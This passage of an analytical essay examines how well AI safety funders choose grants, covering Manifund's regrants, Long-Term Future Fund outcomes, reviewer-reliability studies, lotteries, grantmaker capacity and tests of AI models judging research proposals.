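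In effect, the regrantors get 24 per cent of the $32 million because they supplied 24 per cent of the 2023 money. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the regrantors' stake |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6M |
| Timaeus deserves half of the credit for Resolution's grant | $19.1M |
| Timaeus deserves 10 per cent | $3.8M |
| Only Resolution's $108M base grant counts | $5.2M |
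| Donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 each get 20 per cent of Timaeus in new shares | $3.9M |

The last row matters because companies usually issue new shares to new investors, which shrinks existing shareholders' stakes. Manifund leaves this out. If each later year's donors received new shares amounting to more than about 12 per cent of Timaeus, the early stake would be worth less than the regranting budget.

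A more basic objection is that the $160 million is a cost. Investors value a company by the profits they expect, but Resolution will spend its grant. If it spends everything and learns nothing useful about alignment, Manifund's method will still show a 53-fold return. The method assumes that Coefficient Giving was right to make the grant, and Resolution is too new for its research to confirm that. The later money also wasn't wholly independent of the early money. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, told Manifund that its public support had probably played a significant role in winning later grants. That support could have helped whether or not the regrantors were right about the research.

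The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrantors. In 2025 Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, and credited Manifund with helping it start several months sooner and with more financial security. If there was a 10 per cent chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrants, their counterfactual impact would be $3.2 million, plus the value of the extra months. The chance would have to be 24 per cent for the impact to reach $7.6 million without counting those months.

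Manifund argues that even a three-month head start is very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. That argument works only if research that got a head start in 2023 is still three months ahead when it is needed.

Manifund also picked this example after seeing how it turned out, so the result is a poor guide to future grants. If each of the 201 projects that regrantors have backed had a 1 per cent chance of growing this much through luck, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one such success. The choice of example doesn't affect the comparison with the budget, because the $5.2 million includes the cost of every disappointing grant.

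Timaeus's success also isn't evidence that regrantors choose better than the recommenders in the S-process, since both chose it. By Manifund's calculation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 is now worth $24 million. The regrantors chose Timaeus earlier and had far less money to spend, which counts in their favour, but a single success also looks larger relative to a small budget.

The research is better evidence than the money. According to Richardson, the grant was meant to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training, was worth pursuing. Timaeus and its collaborators have since published many papers, and Richardson believes it was worth pursuing, but admits to having little expertise in the subject.

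### Manifund's other regrants

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund lists five more successes, which it chose partly by asking an AI model to rank all its regrants in hindsight.

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia and the researcher Joseph Bloom | $27,500 in July 2023 | Free tools for studying the inside of AI models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness | $7,200 in October 2023 | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M and assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 |
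| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 in 2023 and 2024 | Growth from a part-time project to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in late 2023 | Growth from eight people to about 40, and early tests for scheming by AI models |
| WMDP, a set of about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge | $190,000 in January 2024 | A standard test of whether researchers have removed such knowledge from a model |

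Other researchers use Neuronpedia and WMDP, which is good evidence that their grantmakers chose well and doesn't depend on what later funders think of them. Neuronpedia started as an idea for a game, so its regrantors were more accurate about the person behind it than about the plan.

Long's case shows what a very small grant can do. Joel Becker found that Long, a leading expert, was hesitating to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid for five weeks of research so that Long didn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. Long might have founded Eleos anyway, but few foundations would have processed a grant as small as $7,200. Apollo is weaker evidence about regranting because it had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund itself finds this example less exciting.

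Richardson also named three regrants as poor fits for the programme. The first was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks for a magazine published by his own organisation. Hendrycks objected that the magazine was only weeks old and that his WMDP grant, which had similar features, would have been a fairer example. The second was $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might help companies train more capable models. The third was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a European policy group that seemed to be growing too fast for its leaders' experience. Gleave still supports that grant, partly because SaferAI can't take Open Philanthropy's money.

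None of the three projects had failed. Austin Chen of Manifund noticed that most involved a large grant from one very busy regrantor to an established organisation, and thought donors could have made such grants without Manifund. Some of the 201 projects surely produced nothing, and a list of those would be more useful for judging the regrantors, because a donor can't estimate a success rate from the best six.

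### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to assess every grant from two of the Long-Term Future Fund's rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
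| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met Sempere's expectations. If the six projects with unknown outcomes also met them, the figure would be 74 per cent. The gap is wide because Sempere relied mainly on brief internet searches. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

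Even the clear cases needed judgement. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counted this as better than expected but could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, but then thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks. A fund that backs only safe projects will have few failures but may miss the most valuable work. Sempere also found that people who had already done similar work tended to do better. This supports looking at an applicant's record, though doing so favours people who can afford to work unpaid first.

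Sempere showed the individual assessments to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. A public assessment, especially a wrong one, could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. This is a good reason to keep individual assessments private, but a fund could still publish totals like those in the table.

*Review of Past Grants*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises the fund for reporting its payments but not their results. It highlights a $100,000 grant, awarded in July 2022, for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. The grant appears to have failed, but a single grant among hundreds, whether bad or very good, is weak evidence about the managers' judgement.

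Coefficient Giving checks results before it renews a grant, but a renewal is not independent evidence that the original choice was good, because Coefficient Giving judges the results itself.

### Whether reviewers agree about the same proposals

Science funders have much more data, but most of it shows whether reviewers agree with one another rather than whether they are right. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about quality. An application's score seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from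 the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

But the 25 applications had all won funding in real life, so the reviewers were trying to rank good proposals against other good ones. Erosheva and colleagues examined 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from another biomedical programme, covering the whole range of quality. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals themselves, was above 0.6 in both sets, but it could fall to zero when they looked only at the best proposals. Reviewers are apparently much better at recognising weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

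Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. A funder therefore can't expect much improvement from removing a few strict reviewers or hiring specialists, but it can average more opinions:

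```
reliability of an average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

n = number of reviewers
r = reliability of one reviewer
```

Earlier studies found r between 0.17 and 0.37, so by this formula a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. If r is 0.3, the Long-Term Future Fund's five managers in 2020 would have reached 0.68 by all scoring every application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders would reach 0.84 the same way, but they don't have time to study every application. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low agreement among people also limits how closely an AI judge can match them.

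Discussion can make a group look more reliable than it is. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation of the NIH experiment, reports that agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05 because each panel had reached its own consensus. The S-process relies heavily on discussion, so it may have the same problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could test this by having two groups of six recommenders discuss the same applications separately and comparing their final numbers.

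The exact figures probably don't apply to alignment. NIH reviewers score established kinds of research against common criteria, whereas alignment grantmakers disagree about which kinds of research could work at all. But alignment grantmakers' shared backgrounds may lead them to agree more often without being more accurate. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a literature review that found scientific peer review to be, at best, a weak predictor of later research performance.

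### Funding people and deciding quickly

Many alignment grantmakers choose promising people to fund and let them change their plans. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, has long done this in biology, appointing scientists for about five years and reviewing them leniently the first time. A typical NIH grant, by contrast, lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

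*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH grants. It gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the institute's scientists and compared how each group's work changed over time. By its preferred estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 per cent. The institute's scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. One would expect more successes and more failures if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

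The institute did not choose scientists at random, so it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do well. The scientists it chose also had generous budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than the others. Azoulay and colleagues could not separate the effect of choosing people from that of longer funding or better feedback, and doubted the programme would be easy to expand.

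For alignment, the study best supports long, flexible grants to researchers with strong records. The institute's scientists were already established, whereas many regrants go to people early in their careers. The scientists' results also took four or five years to surpass the comparison group's, which is far longer than most regrants last and perhaps longer than alignment researchers have. But a grantmaker can still copy the institute's tolerance for failure in a short grant by basing renewal on what the researcher learned.

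There is less evidence on speed. Fast Grants gave scientists quick funding during the COVID-19 pandemic and then surveyed the recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) reports that 57 per cent of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78 per cent said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding freely. These answers show that ordinary grants take up scientists' time and limit what they study, but not that funders choose better projects when they decide quickly. The respondents were also likely to favour quick funding because they had just received it. Alignment researchers who depend on several short grants may lose as much time to applications, but confirming this would require surveying them.

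An older programme at the US National Science Foundation, which made small, fast grants for exploratory research, resembles regranting more closely. The Good Science Project, which works to improve science funding, cites a 2013 evaluation by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander that found transformative results from about one grant in ten. That is encouraging for funders who make many small, risky grants, although the figure alone doesn't show how many slower grants would have done as well.

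### What lotteries can measure

If reviewers can remove weak proposals but can't rank strong ones, a funder loses little by drawing lots among those that pass. Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery among the applications that experts judge good enough. The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported signs of greater diversity in the winners' ethnicity and institutions after a year. The trial has also reduced reviewers' work, but its long-term effect on research is unknown.

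A lottery also creates a fair comparison, because chance alone decides who wins. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery for shortlisted applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5 per cent fewer papers and received 6 per cent more citations than losers, so the money had no clear effect.

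But the study covered so few people that the plausible range for papers ran from 33 per cent fewer to 39 per cent more. Some unsuccessful applicants may also have found other funding. An alignment researcher who can't pay rent without a grant may have to leave the field, so funding could matter more in alignment than it did in New Zealand.

The method is more useful to alignment funders than that result. When the Long-Term Future Fund could afford only some of the projects scoring between 2.5 and 2.9, it could have drawn lots among them and tracked the outcomes of all of them, funded or not. This would have measured how much its money helped projects near the threshold. It would not have shown whether the managers were right to score other projects much lower, because those projects would not have been in the draw.

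### How a study could compare the arrangements

The cheapest study would use old applications, such as the 878 that the Long-Term Future Fund received in the year to March 2023. With their permission, researchers could find out what all the applicants had done since, including the rejected ones who got money elsewhere. They would remove names and any sign of who received a grant, then ask people who had no part in the original decisions to score the results. They would have to set the scoring rules beforehand and include assessors who disagree about which alignment research is useful.

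Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme could supply another set of rejected applicants. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, it rejected 612 applicants, some of them because the evaluators could not study their ideas deeply enough.

Assessors would recognise some of the work, so the blinding would be imperfect. Grants also give people more time to work, which would make funded projects look better even if the managers had chosen at random. To separate this effect from the managers' skill at choosing, researchers could check whether high scores predicted success among funded projects and, separately, among rejected applicants who found money elsewhere.

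Comparing a committee with regrantors or an S-process panel would need a new trial. Each group could choose 50 projects from the same 300 applications without seeing the others' choices. A funder would then pay for a random half of the projects that only one group chose, and have assessors score the results three years later. Results from projects that every group chose would not help show which group chooses better.

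This trial would still be unfair to regrantors, who often find people who never apply. In a second trial, each group could therefore spend $5 million however it liked, and assessors would later score every grant, including the failures.

Either trial would have to be large. If one group's projects succeeded 50 per cent of the time and another's 30 per cent, researchers would need about 90 projects from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If only rare successes matter, and the rates are one in ten for one group and one in twenty for the other, they would need about 430 from each. At $50,000 per project, those 860 projects would cost $43 million, or about 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026. Most of the money would go to projects that some grantmaker already wanted to fund, so the main thing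 the trial would add is work for the assessors.

A trial that began in early 2027 would not produce results until 2030 or later. Researchers could start on the old applications immediately.

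## How much money the available grantmakers can judge

Even a good grantmaker can study only a limited number of projects. Funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but they have not tripled the number of people who decide where it goes. Manifund's estimate of the total staff at eleven funders rose from 109 in July 2026 to 126 in November, and some of that increase may come from better counting.

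### Dollars and grants per person

The next table shows each funder's expected 2026 giving and number of 2025 grants per staff member, using estimates of staff in November 2026.

| Funder | 2026 money per staff member | 2025 grants per staff member | Average grant in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $83M | none | none |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | no figure | no figure |
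| Lightcone Commons | $22.5M | not yet open | not yet open |
| Coefficient Giving | $13.3M | 3 | $1.8M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 14 | $370,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $6.4M | 9 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $4M | 117 | $26,000 |

Manifund's staff handle 39 times as many grants per person as Coefficient Giving's, but less than a third as much money. They can handle so many grants because regrantors and donors choose the projects, and the staff mostly check the grants and pay them out.

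Coefficient Giving's figure is also misleading because its 75 staff include people who don't choose grants. The head of its AI governance team expected a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, more than twice that figure.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ten staff run the process, but outsiders do most of the judging. If twelve recommenders each spent the expected 30 hours on the 2026 main round, they directed $63.13 million in 360 hours, or about $175,000 an hour. Coefficient Giving's 75 staff direct about $7,400 an hour if each works 1,800 hours a year. The gap is actually smaller, because recommenders work longer than 30 hours and speculators have already looked at most of the projects. But even at 90 hours each, recommenders would direct about $58,000 an hour.

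All these averages make large grants look efficient. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to decide on $160 million for Resolution, and it could not have studied 3,200 requests for $50,000 in that time. At its average of $7,400 granted per hour of staff time, a $50,000 request would get less than seven hours, including legal checks and payment.

### The strain on recommenders in 2026

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund told its recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. That allows about nine minutes for each of the about 200 proposals, before subtracting any time for meetings.

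The fund required recommenders to skim all 200 projects and form opinions on at least 50. If twelve people each judge 50 projects, the average project gets three opinions. If one reviewer's opinion has a reliability of 0.3, three opinions combined have a reliability of 0.56, compared with 0.84 for all twelve. In practice, popular projects get many opinions and others get almost none.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender whom Mowshowitz calls Zack, reports that the compulsory work alone took much more than 30 hours. In one task, recommenders had an hour to rate their interest in each of 150 to 200 applications on a scale of 0 to 4, which left about 20 seconds per application. The funders settle each recommender's budget at the end, and Zack thought people who put in more time tended to get more money to direct. Someone who stopped at 30 hours would therefore probably have less influence.

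Zack also noticed mistakes that more time or training might have prevented. One experienced recommender drew curves that gave no value to money beyond $1.7 million, whichever organisation received it, until Zack objected. A recommender who may have been the same person thought the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall.

The organisers disputed some details, saying that recommenders could use the software to divide the proposals among themselves, and that a fault Zack had complained about affected three proposals and lasted less than a day after someone reported it. They also pointed out that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so urgent projects did not all have to wait for the recommenders.

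Mowshowitz considers Zack's specific criticisms valid but still views the process positively. The difference may be partly due to experience, since it was Zack's first round and Mowshowitz's fourth, and Mowshowitz had already evaluated many of the applicants. Even so, Mowshowitz felt very short of time, and has sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours on a round. Small tasks and repeated passes through every application took up much of the basic time commitment.

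Zack doesn't think the resulting grants are bad. Before the funders had decided the round, Zack guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better process could achieve with the same budget. If the true figure is only slightly above half, fixing the process would be worth almost as much as doubling the money.

Lightcone Commons asks its evaluators to spend more time but cover fewer applications. They need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round, or 120 to 170 hours in a first year with four rounds. A screening team reads and tags every application on arrival, which helps evaluators find those in their own subjects. Mowshowitz plans to skip most projects outside a few core interests.

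A proposal that falls between specialisms may therefore never get past the screening team. Evaluators also have a reason to concentrate on large requests, because their fee is 2 per cent of the grant. An evaluator who spends ten hours on a successful application earns $1,000 if it is for $50,000 and $20,000 if it is for $1 million.

### What Anthropic's share sale could add

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 60 times what funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. When employees give shares to charity, the company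 matches the gift with shares of its own.

Grantmakers can't spend most of this yet. The founders' pledge and the public benefit fund are stated plans, and the Associated Press gives no deadline for either. Gifts that employees have already made are more certain, because a donor can't take shares back from a charity. But if the charity is a donor-advised fund, the money can stay there for years. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, after Lightcone's second round ends in January. The share price could also fall before then.

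Hardly any of the money has a stated connection to alignment. The KSL report mostly mentions global poverty, health and animal welfare, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Coefficient Giving, which expects much more money from new donors, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July. In 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit they have not named, so they no longer stand to profit personally.

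The next table shows how many more staff the founders' $112 billion would require if funders matched Coefficient Giving's ratio of $13.3 million per person. It ignores taxes and changes in the share price.

| Share going to AI safety | Given away over 20 years | Given away over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $112M a year, 8 staff | $448M a year, 34 staff |
| 10 per cent | $560M a year, 42 staff | $2.2B a year, 168 staff |
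| 25 per cent | $1.4B a year, 105 staff | $5.6B a year, 420 staff |

In the slowest case, existing funders could handle the money by hiring a few people. If the founders gave a tenth of it to AI safety within five years, the field would need to hire more than 140 people, the number who now work at its main funders.

Past giving by technology executives supports the slower cases. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by the Associated Press, says that few of them have managed to give away most of their wealth, although he thinks the dangers and promise of AI should make these donors move faster. Mowshowitz expects many of these donors to be busy and know little about the field, and by default to choose safe, familiar organisations or leave the money unspent for a long time. They may also fear that their friendships will change once people know they have money to give. Shared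 evaluators could help with both problems, if there are enough of them by the spring.

### Hiring, regranting and passing money on

If donors offered another $1 billion a year for AI safety, distributing it would take about 33 new grantmakers, each handling $30 million a year. Hazell counted only 30 to 60 people doing this work worldwide. Many of the best candidates are researchers or run organisations that depend on grants, so hiring them takes people away from the work the money is meant to fund.

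Adding regrantors is easier than hiring staff, as Manifund argues, but each regrantor distributes much less money than a staff member. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 programme, or about $154,000 each. At that rate, distributing $1 billion would take about 6,500 regrantors. Bigger budgets would reduce the number, but they would also push regrantors away from the small projects they are good at finding and towards the large, well-known organisations that foundations can fund without them.

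A funder can also make large grants to organisations, such as FAR.AI, that pass some of the money on. One grant from a foundation can then fund dozens of smaller projects, chosen by people who know the research. But someone still has to judge each project, and FAR.AI is already short of evaluators. The extra layer may also make funding more cautious. Mowshowitz worries that much of the new money will go to regranting organisations that are bureaucratic, conservative and likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

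Large grants for an organisation's own research need the least judging per dollar. Six grants the size of Resolution's, at $160 million each, would use up $960 million. Five more teams that could each spend that much well would be hard to find, and funders would have to start looking for them, or helping to create them, years before the money arrived.

### What AI can judge

Funders already use AI to save reading time. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used software to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes, based on seven features of notes that had proved useful in the past. Lightcone gives its evaluators a generous allowance for running language models, to use as they choose. People still choose the projects in both cases.

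There is much less evidence that AI could make the choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

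To select clear cases, Baig and colleagues then kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60 per cent of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues found that every other model they tested scored within the range guessing could produce. They estimated that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time, based on comparing scores by people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs for which one such person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

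Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on these pairs, even though both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models' errors would matter in a real grant round. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of researchers' preferences, the models often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A screening tool trained on a funder's past grants could similarly reproduce the staff's habits.

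The human figure of 77 per cent also somewhat overstates how well people judge proposals, because it covers only the clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53 per cent of the time. The labels are also opinions, as nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better.

Readers of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought the test restricted both the researchers and the models too much. Researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while the models wrote relatively little reasoning, could not search the web and had no discussion stage. The test also leaves out much of what grantmakers look at, such as the applicant's record and what former colleagues say about them. Since one model wrote all the proposals to a similar standard, the results don't show whether AI can spot hopeless applications among real ones.

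AI does far better when someone else has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, and suggests that the test may measure experimental design more than research taste.

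*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science when it compared AI models with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

For now, a funder could sensibly ask AI whether the researcher's eight-month plan would answer her question, whether $50,000 is enough and whether someone has already done the work, but a person should decide whether the question matters. Even the simpler checks will get harder as applicants use AI. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, so funders may soon learn little about an applicant from a polished plan.

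A funder that lets AI reject applications can check for mistakes by having people read a random sample of the rejects. If they read 20 and none deserves a grant, the funder can be fairly confident that fewer than one in seven of all the rejects deserve one. If they read 60 and none deserves a grant, that falls to fewer than one in 20. Reading 60 applications at half an hour each would take 30 hours, as much time as the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects a recommender to spend on an entire round.
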